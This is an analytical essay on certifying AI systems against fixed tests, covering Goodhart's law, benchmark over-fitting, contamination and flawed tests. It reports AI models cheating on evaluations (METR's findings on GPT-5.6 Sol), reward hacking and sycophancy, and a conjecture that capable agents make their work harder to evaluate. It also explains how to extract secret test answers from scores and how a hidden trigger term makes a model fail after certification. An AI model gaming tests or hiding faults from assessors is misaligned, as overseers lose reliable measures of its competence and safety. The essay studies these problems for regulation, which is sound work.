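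Wang and Huang also offer an index for predicting where the distortions will fall, which divides each dimension's weight by its real value. They use it to explain sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If human raters can't easily distinguish a pleasing answer from a correct one, training rewards user satisfaction too much and the agent puts too much effort into it. This is plausible, but the index is less reliable than they claim. They say that a tested dimension with an index above 1 always receives more than the ideal effort. Suppose there are three equally valuable dimensions, where the first two have rewards of 1.1 and 10 and the third is untested. With the other settings of the small example, the first dimension has an index of 1.05 but receives only 3 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal third, because the second receives nearly all of it.

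In their second proposition, Wang and Huang prove that the share of an agent's quality dimensions covered by an evaluation falls towards zero as tools multiply, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions and one with 20 tools has at least 210. An evaluation that covers three dimensions per tool would therefore cover at most 55 per cent of the first agent's dimensions and 29 per cent of the second's. The result follows from their assumptions, but an assessor could reasonably ignore many pairs of tools that hardly interact.

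Their further claim, that reward hacking must get worse without limit as coverage falls, doesn't follow. In the small example, if the number of untested dimensions rises from 1 to 99 and there is still only one tested dimension, coverage falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but the loss of quality also falls, from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is because nearly all the value now lies in untested dimensions, which the agent still weighs correctly against one another. The loss could grow if the reward for the tested dimension grew too, but the proof doesn't establish this.

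Wang and Huang separate these propositions from two conjectures that they say they have not proved. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent will begin to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that, past that level of capability, a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off. Both also assume that evaluations do not cover more as agents become more capable, and may cover less. A regulator should treat the conjectures as a reason to watch for such behaviour rather than as a forecast.

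### Learning the test from its scores

In the example, all twenty versions existed before the developer saw any scores. If she instead uses each score to decide what to change next, she starts to learn the test itself. Yang and Chen exclude this situation from their statistical guarantee, which covers only a fixed set of candidates.

Suppose the 200 items are yes-or-no questions, and the assessor keeps them secret but reports exact scores. The developer submits a list of answers, then changes one answer and submits the list again. The score rises by one if the new answer is right and falls by one if it is wrong. By repeating this for each item, she learns all 200 answers within 201 submissions, without seeing any of the questions.

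An assessor would probably notice the developer changing one answer at a time, but she could also raise her score by guessing at random. She submits many random lists of answers. By chance, some score a little over 100 and some a little under. She reverses every answer in the lists that scored under 100, which makes them slightly better than chance as well. For each question, she then takes the majority answer across all the lists. Each list is right on only about 53 per cent of the questions, but combining them raises the score. A vote of 200 lists would score about 79 per cent, and a vote of 520 would reach the pass mark of about 90 per cent, though she would still get only half of any new questions right.

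This can happen without anyone deliberately attacking the test. Suppose an engineer rewrites the software's instructions, keeps the new wording if the score rises, and then tries another. He is also collecting information about the test. Some of his changes will help with discharge letters in general and others only with these 200, and he can't tell which from the score alone.

How much information about the test leaks depends on what the assessor reports and how often. A list of the letters the software got wrong reveals more than a total score, which reveals more than a pass or fail. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that a group of sellers could pool their models and scores to learn about a shared test, even if the assessor used cryptography to hide every question during testing. They also prove that an assessor can slow the leak by adding a little randomness to the pass-or-fail decision.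 A developer who may submit only one version a year will learn very little from any of these methods.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide the failures of an optimised measure into four kinds, according to their cause.

Regressional Goodhart is the general case of the best of twenty versions scoring highest partly by luck. The measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is an error, so selecting for a high M partly selects for a high ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a system that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest form of Goodhart to correct, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes, because a statistician who knows the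 typical size of the error can discount high scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A summary that mentions more facts from the discharge letter may be more useful, until it gets so long that the family doctor stops reading it. The people who chose the measure may have missed this limit because they studied only ordinary summaries. The relationship may also change abruptly, as when wind speed exceeds an instrument's range. Discounting for noise won't help, because the data from ordinary summaries contain no sign of the problem.

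Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality. Making an answer longer without adding information raises its predicted quality but doesn't make it better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The developer who probes a test with random lists of answers is an example, because she exploits a rule the assessor set. The engineer who keeps whatever raises the score produces a similar gap between score and competence without meaning to, mostly through the regressional effect. An assessor who sees only the two final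 scores couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

Mathematicians have found that when someone optimises a measure very hard, how large the gap between score and competence can become depends largely on how often the measure's error takes extreme values. A distribution has a thin tail if extreme values are extremely rare, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they are much more common, as with people's wealth.

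Suppose the highest scorer is chosen from a million candidate systems. If the errors in their scores have a thin tail, hardly any candidate can reach the top through error alone, so the winner usually combines a lucky error with real ability. If the errors have a heavy tail and ability does not, a few candidates have enormous errors, and one of them wins, probably with ordinary ability.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how selecting on an imperfect measure affects the goal under several distributions, mostly assuming that the measure's error is independent of the goal. When both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving as selection becomes stricter, although the measure gradually gets worse at ranking the top candidates. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves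 and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal first improves and then falls back to its average without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its suggestions are. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The algorithm that did best on the measure achieved a satisfaction score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate strongly with satisfaction overall even when the algorithm that scores highest on it satisfies users very poorly.

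When the error depends on the goal, the tail of the error is not enough to predict the outcome, because it also matters which candidates have the large errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that with bell curves, optimisation still improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error, which they call benign. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, which they call strong Goodhart. In that example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

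Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from this work that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows relatively heavier. For general-purpose AI, they say, nobody can write down the real goal, so nobody can measure the error's tail or predict when optimisation will stop helping. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

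Their point about the breaking point is convincing, but not knowing the shape of the tail doesn't make the harmful case the likely one. They expect it because a measure leaves out many aspects of human preferences, and the error can grow along any of them. This is an intuition about the world, not a consequence of the theorems. The little direct evidence they could have used suggests the opposite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with thin-tailed error, though they warn that future reward models may differ.

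The heavy-tailed theorems also don't fit a percentage-based certificate very well. The test score and the true success rate both lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the gap between them can't grow as large as a power law allows. This limit provides only limited reassurance, because the model in Buchsbaum and colleagues' proof scores 100 per cent on the test and fails everywhere else.

The tail matters more if the goal is to avoid harm to patients. One missed blood test might do more damage than a thousand missing commas, but the percentage counts each faulty summary equally. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in such cases the tail of the error comes from the goal. If a few failures are catastrophic, a measure that ignores severity will be least accurate for the systems that cause them. A regulator should therefore worry more about heavy tails when certifying a system whose worst mistakes could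 kill someone than one that sorts invoices.

### When aiming at the test improves the system

Optimising for a certificate can improve a system when the test covers most of what matters. A summary that lists every medication change correctly is better for the family doctor, so a developer who spends six months on this has done useful work. If the test also checked whether urgent findings came first, the certificate would reward both kinds of work, and developers would have less reason to neglect one for the other.

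It also matters whether competence is the easiest way to pass. If the words had changed every Friday, the pupil in the spelling test would have done best to learn the whole list. A software developer similarly weighs the effort of memorising the test or searching for a lucky version against the effort of building better software. An assessor can make those shortcuts harder, for example by drawing fresh letters and allowing only one submission.

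Moderate pressure is also safer. A pass mark of 180 reduces the pressure on developers who have comfortably reached it, because they gain nothing from scoring 195, whereas every extra point on a leaderboard may be worth money. But for a developer stuck at 178, access to the whole market may depend on the last two points. The incentive to search for a lucky version is strongest just below the pass mark, where a little luck is enough to pass.

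The theorems don't determine how large the gap will be for a real certificate, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the small example from the finite-evaluation theorem, λ was 0.5 and the loss of quality was 5 per cent. The proposition would also hold if λ were 0.01, when the loss would be about a thousandth of 1 per cent, or 0.9, when it would be 23 per cent.

The results about tails are just as sensitive. They mostly describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict, but real developers stop at some point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that, with a heavy-tailed error, trouble begins once the fraction of candidates selected falls to about the ratio of error to goal. In one of their examples that ratio was 1 in 256, but the goal also had a tail, and optimisation became harmful only when about one candidate in four million was selected.

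## How far AI systems have over-fitted to fixed tests

Researchers can measure over-fitting by building a second test in the same way as the first and running the same systems on both. An over-fitted system will score lower on the second test, but so will every system if the new questions happen to be harder. Much of the disagreement about these measurements is over how to distinguish these two causes.

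### Two image tests, rebuilt

Through the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition systems on two public sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet. They tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, which should have produced considerable over-fitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding both tests. They drew new photographs from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure, producing 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

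Every model they tried did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts:

old score − new score = over-fitting + difference in difficulty + luck in the new sample

With 10,000 images, luck accounts for only about one point either way. Separating the other two parts, over-fitting and harder images, requires scores from many models. Newer models lost less than older ones, though over-fitting should have made them lose more, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the old images. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the best model lost 10.7. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10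 test, and the order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

It seems odd that such a careful copy should turn out harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet fall to the way the copy was matched to the original. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people whether each label fitted its picture, and used the share who agreed as a gauge of how clear the picture was. With so few people, some unclear pictures got a high share by luck. The candidates included more unclear pictures than ImageNet did, so too many of them slipped into the copy. (The best of twenty versions looks better than it is for the same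 reason.)

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image. On average, 85.2 per cent accepted the label of an original image, but 80.7 per cent accepted the label of a new one. After correcting for this difference, the researchers could not explain about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy. Over-fitting may account for some of the rest, but so could other small differences between the two sets of images.

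### Thousands of attempts at the same test

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but on the private part only at the end. If the division is random, neither part is systematically harder, so a pattern of higher scores on the public part suggests over-fitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

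The competitions showed very little over-fitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, it typically came to less than one percentage point of accuracy, even though some competitions had received tens of thousands of submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy, five had larger gaps. In one of these, the organisers had not divided the data at random. The other four had very small tests or, in one case, data from only seven people. A finer statistical check found more small gaps than chance would usually produce, mostly among the best submissions, so some over-fitting probably occurred, but it was too small to matter much.

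This surprised specialists, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes. A contestant can in theory work out the answers to a secret test from the scores it receives, but most contestants seem to have found it easier to build better models. Researchers have also suggested that a test with many possible answers per question is harder to over-fit than a yes-or-no test.

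The result is less reassuring about a certificate than it seems. Kaggle ranks the winners on the private part of the test data, so a contestant who over-fits to the public part gains nothing and may lose the prize. A developer who faces a fixed test with a pass mark has no such reason to avoid over-fitting. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of over-fitting, and the invented standard for discharge letters has 200.

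Automated tuning software can try hundreds of settings for a model and keep whichever does best on a fixed set of validation data. Sometimes it rejects settings that would have done better on new cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some degree of this in about 40 per cent of runs.

### When the answers are on the web

The image models and most of the Kaggle entries learned from training data that was kept separate from the test. A language model learns from a large part of the public web, where anyone may have posted the test questions and answers. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes two ways scores become inflated. Contamination occurs when test items get into the training data. Overtraining occurs when developers train a model too heavily on the kind of task the test contains, which they can do without seeing any test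 items.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the nearest recent equivalent to the rebuilt image tests. It repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo, whose benchmark, MaxxBench, takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test, slightly changes the requirements or starting code, and updates the scoring to match. One change requires lowercase file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 per cent of the original tasks and 68.0 per cent of the changed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 and 62.5 per cent respectively.

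Falls of 15.8 and 13.3 points are far larger than is typical on Kaggle. But the changed tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were, and two models are too few to repeat the comparison between older and newer systems that helped settle the ImageNet question. With only 89 tasks, the true falls could also be several points larger or smaller. A programmer who had seen neither version might also lose a few points on the changed tasks, so her result would be a useful baseline.

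Other evidence suggests that at least one of these models had seen test material. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents that work through a computer's command line and scores them with rules that the agents aren't supposed to see. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such hidden rules, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3 per cent of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found possible hidden rules in the newer model's work on 9 of 63 tasks and in the older model's on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 and 6 out of 66.

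An automatic judge counted the matches in this repeat, and some of them may not be evidence of over-fitting. In one task, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and it named the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Textbooks on harmony give vocal ranges, so the model could have learned them there. But the newer model also kept following a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain without over-fitting.

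### What recited questions are worth

The same paper's most direct evidence of contamination comes from tests on base models, language models that have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers showed four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

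The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. By this strict rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3 per cent of the questions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1 per cent of those in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and 0.8 per cent of GSM8K.

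It is much less clear how much the recited questions add to a score. The paper recalculates each model's results with every leaked question marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moves it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5.0 points, and the other two lose 1.5 and 1.3.

This penalty doesn't measure how ERNIE would score on fresh questions, because it marks every leaked question wrong, including those the model could have solved without having seen them. ERNIE scored 100 per cent on HumanEval, so marking 96.3 per cent of the problems wrong had to leave it with about 3.7 per cent, however good it is at programming. A better comparison, which the published figures allow, is between its accuracy on leaked questions and on the rest. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 once the leaked 80.1 per cent counted as wrong,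 so it had answered about 92 per cent of the leaked questions correctly and about 86 per cent of the rest. At the lower rate across the whole test, its score would have dropped by about five points, not 74.

The five-point figure may still be too low. ERNIE may have memorised some of the remaining questions without reciting them word for word, and it may recite easier questions more readily. Testing it on new mathematics problems would be more conclusive than either calculation.

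An estimate for MMLU, a general knowledge test, gives a similar figure. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled 513 MMLU questions and looked for matching text that models might have trained on. They found it for 13.8 per cent of the questions and estimated that this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. When they instead hid an answer option or a word and asked six models to fill it in, 72.5 per cent of the questions produced signs of memorisation. The two methods measure different things, and the gap between their results shows how much any claim about contamination depends on the method.

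### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A developer can also benefit from deciding which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The paper counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

Singh, Nan and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together accounted for about 30 per cent. To test the effect of training on this data, they trained a small model on different mixtures. Without any data from the site, the model won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons on a related automatic test. When 70 per cent of the mixture came from the site, it won 49.9 per cent, but its MMLU score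 did not improve.

The site's operators disputed parts of this analysis. Not all of the gain is over-fitting, since a model that has learned what the site's users like may well please other users too. But the flat MMLU score suggests that the model's rise on the leaderboard would have been of little use to a buyer who wanted a more knowledgeable model.

### Errors in the test itself

A faulty test can also produce a wrong score, whether or not anyone has tuned a system to it. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, shows how over-fitting and faulty tests can combine. In each task, a model must repair a real fault in public software, and tests are then run on the repaired program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently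 in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One required a function to be called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, and a capable model with no inside knowledge would fail most of those. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, not far below the 83.6 per cent that a model would score by solving all the other tasks.

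Faults like these make a model look worse than it is, but contamination can turn them to a model's advantage. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the right name, while an equally able model that hasn't will fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one its reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

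OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. The company doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so its audit shows that contamination happened across the industry but not how much it raised scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer, similar benchmark. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes a second audit, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an independent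 check of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15 to 24 per cent.

Some tests again rejected correct work, but others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this second fault as the most common in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The leading model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, or 80.3 per cent, but by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. The score alone can't show whether it passed them because the tests were lax, because it guessed what they required or because it had memorised the solutions.

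*SWE-ABS* (2026) tried to measure the effect of lax tests by strengthening those for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 proposed repairs, roughly one in five, and the top five agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. This drop is about as large as those on the changed programming tasks, but over-fitting need not explain any of it, because the tasks stayed the same and the older tests had accepted work that failed the stricter ones. Language models wrote the new tests, so some of those may be wrong too.

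In extreme cases, a system can pass test tasks without any competence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten tests for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline booking tasks. Such a test can give a misleading score even if developers haven't over-fitted to it, and rewriting the questions wouldn't help if the scoring stayed the same.

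### Three scores for one model

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than any of these faults. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before.

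According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does. If METR counted it as success, the figure was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several long tasks then had too little data. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

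With a pass mark of 24 hours, Sol would have failed under the usual rule on cheating and passed under the other two, so a standard would have to specify how to score cheating as well as which harness to use. Assessors would also have to be able to detect the cheating. Their independence matters too. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post before publication.

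### What happened in schools

None of these AI tests decided whether a company could sell its product. Researchers have measured for decades what happens in schools when a fixed test carries serious consequences.

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalized its schools based on their pupils' scores on a new state test. The federal government also tested samples of pupils in the same subjects, but those results had no consequences for schools. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared the two sets of results in *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on the federal test. Eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.52 and 0.13 respectively.

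A gain of 0.61 standard deviations would lift an average pupil above about 73 per cent of the original group, whereas a gain of 0.17 would lift her above only 57 per cent. Roughly a quarter of the improvement showed up on the independent test. The gap was wider in fourth-grade reading, where state scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years while federal scores did not rise at all. Some of the missing gains may be real, because the state test could have covered material that the federal one left out, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

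*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), an earlier study, came closer to rebuilding a test. It followed an American school district that replaced one commercial test with another. Third-grade mathematics results dropped by about half a school year at first, then recovered over the next four years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year below pupils in the last year of its official use. The pupils had apparently become better at whichever test counted, with little sign that they knew more mathematics.

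In Kentucky, unlike in ImageNet and Kaggle, consequences depended on scores that people could learn to raise. Kentucky is therefore better evidence of the pressure a certificate would create, though poor evidence of how many points a language model would gain. The comparison between teachers and software developers is also imperfect, partly because a hospital's supplier may have more to lose from a bad product than a school has from a narrow lesson.

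### Rankings and pass marks

The gap varies too much for any single correction to be safe. It was usually below one point on Kaggle, while in Kentucky about three-quarters of the mathematics gain did not appear on the independent test. For language models, contamination is certain in some cases, but estimates of how much it raises scores are rough.

Rankings hold up better than scores when every system has had similar access to the test. The new ImageNet pictures lowered every model's accuracy but left the order nearly intact, and Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the changed programming tasks. Rankings are less reliable if only some developers have trained on the answers. They can also change when the top scores are very close. All top 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*, and the leader fell to fifth.

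A stable ranking helps a buyer choose the better of two products, but it is less useful to a regulator, because a certificate depends on an absolute pass mark. If a regulator had required 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, many of the models that Recht and colleagues examined would have earned a certificate on the old images but none on the new ones, where the best accuracy was 72.2 per cent. Before withdrawing the certificates, the regulator would have to know whether the models were worse than she had thought or the new images were harder. Engstrom and colleagues needed 40 people's judgements of each image to answer most of that question for a single test.

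## How certified systems fail outside the tested conditions

The rebuilt image tests and the changed programming tasks closely resembled the originals. In use, a certified system also has to handle cases unlike any in the test, and it may be brittle or rigid in those cases.

Certification could make a system brittle if developers work on the tested conditions and neglect others. It could also make the system's behaviour rigid if the scoring rewards one kind of response whatever the request. Even without over-fitting, a design can stop changing if the vendor delays repairs to keep a certificate issued for one version.

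### Twenty wordings of one request

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that results on safety benchmarks don't indicate how a model will behave after release. Language models learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, and they sometimes reach the right answer through a shortcut, a feature of the data that is only accidentally associated with that answer. Nobody knows which features a given model relies on, so it's impossible to say which changes to the input will affect its answers.

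Stanovsky and colleagues showed this using AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. A model earns up to one point for each request it refuses. The researchers took 160 of the requests, ten from each of 16 categories, and presented each in 20 ways that changed only the framing and formatting. They gave every version to 11 models and had another language model judge all 35,200 answers.

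The model Qwen2-7B gave advice on smuggling cocaine when the prompt included an instruction to "assist" with the task that followed, but refused the same request when the prompt began with a description of it as a helpful assistant. The gap in safety score between the best and worst wording was at least five percentage points for most of the models, and as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. A model like Mixtral could therefore pass or fail a fixed standard depending on which wording the committee chose.

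Luck alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of 20 results, but when the researchers compared wordings in pairs, a median of 11 out of 45 pairs (24 per cent) differed significantly, where chance would produce about 5 per cent. (Twenty wordings form 190 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the figure of 45.) The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems.

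The experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues is evidence against testing a single wording and assuming that the score holds for others. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems", because they found the fault by testing, without releasing anything. An assessor who drew wordings at random from real requests could use the same zero-failure calculation as before to put an upper limit on the failure rate for requests of that kind. The limit wouldn't apply to wordings that people only start using next year, or to people who search for a wording that makes the system fail.

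Their alternative divides uses of AI into two tiers. High-risk uses such as diagnosis would need a human in the loop and audits of the system's real outputs. Lower-risk uses would need only warnings and labels, as American law requires for hazardous household products. Sorting uses into these tiers would be hard. They put summarisation tools in the lower tier, but the hospital's discharge-letter software is a summarisation tool, and its mistakes could harm a patient. Relying on audits of real outputs could also expose the first patients to errors that a test before release might have caught.

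### The untested side of the car

Stanovsky and colleagues contrast AI with cars, where engineers can expect a car that withstands a fast crash to withstand a slower one. This contrast works for speed but less well for other differences between crashes, as one American crash test showed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. By 2012, virtually every vehicle earned the top rating, "good", in its older frontal test, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated vehicles were small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner takes the impact. IIHS therefore added a test in which the driver's-side front corner hits a barrier at 40 mph.

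Most models did badly at first. Manufacturers then strengthened the occupant compartment, and many lengthened the side airbags. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson earned a good rating on the passenger side. Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side* lists the Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 one grade lower, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester as marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 as poor.

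With the bumper covers off, engineers could see part of the reason in the RAV4 and the Rogue, which looked different on the two sides. The other cars looked symmetrical, but most still did worse on the right, and the engineer in charge concluded that looking at a car was no substitute for crashing it (IIHS, 2016). Even with a good theory of crashes, people could not extrapolate from the left side to the right.

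Toyota said it had improved the driver's side immediately instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides. That was a reasonable choice, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger, and it was also the choice the test rewarded. Passengers seem to have missed an improvement that drivers received, though these results don't show that passengers were worse off than before 2012.

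The institute then developed a passenger-side test, which IIHS (2017) describes as virtually identical to the driver-side test except that the right side takes the impact and a second dummy sits in the passenger seat. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, and that the main remaining weakness was protection for the passenger's head. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that ten models earned a good rating. The 2016 results were for small SUVs, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but manufacturers had known for over a year that the passenger's side might soon count toward ratings.

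The original test appears to have saved lives. The institute found that a driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a poor-rated one. It was evaluating its own programme, and good-rated cars may be safer for other reasons too. Still, AI benchmarks usually lack this kind of evidence linking scores to what happens in use. Manufacturers optimised for a fixed test and drivers benefited on real roads, but for four years nobody had measured the gap between driver and front-passenger protection.

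### The same answers for different reasons

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that assessors must examine an AI model's internal workings as well as its answers, because two models can give identical answers throughout certification and then behave differently in use.

Their proof is easy to follow with an example. Suppose the hospital's software gives each letter x an urgency score s(x) and flags the letter if the score is high. A second version computes

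s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

where v(x) is 1 if the letter contains a code from a new laboratory system and 0 if it doesn't, and W is a large number. If no letter used in certification contains the code, v(x) is always 0 and the two versions give the same score every time. Their accuracy, their confidence and every other figure calculated from their answers will match exactly. When the laboratory switches systems, the second version's scores jump by W. In the paper's numerical demonstration, the sound model was then right 82 per cent of the time and the compromised one 41 per cent.

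Buchsbaum and colleagues' proof, in which a model is right on every test item and wrong everywhere else, depends on the test being finite. Here a longer test would not help, because none of the letters available to the assessor contains the code. But the theorem shows only that such pairs of models can exist, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, and does not show how common they are. Nor does it rule out detecting the fault without examining the model's internals, which the assessor could do if she obtained a few letters from the new laboratory system.

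The paper proposes a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which both a model's predictions and its explanations stay within set limits. The paper covers four kinds of stress: drift (the data change over time), scarcity (there are few training examples), contamination (someone has tampered with the data), and weaker computing resources.

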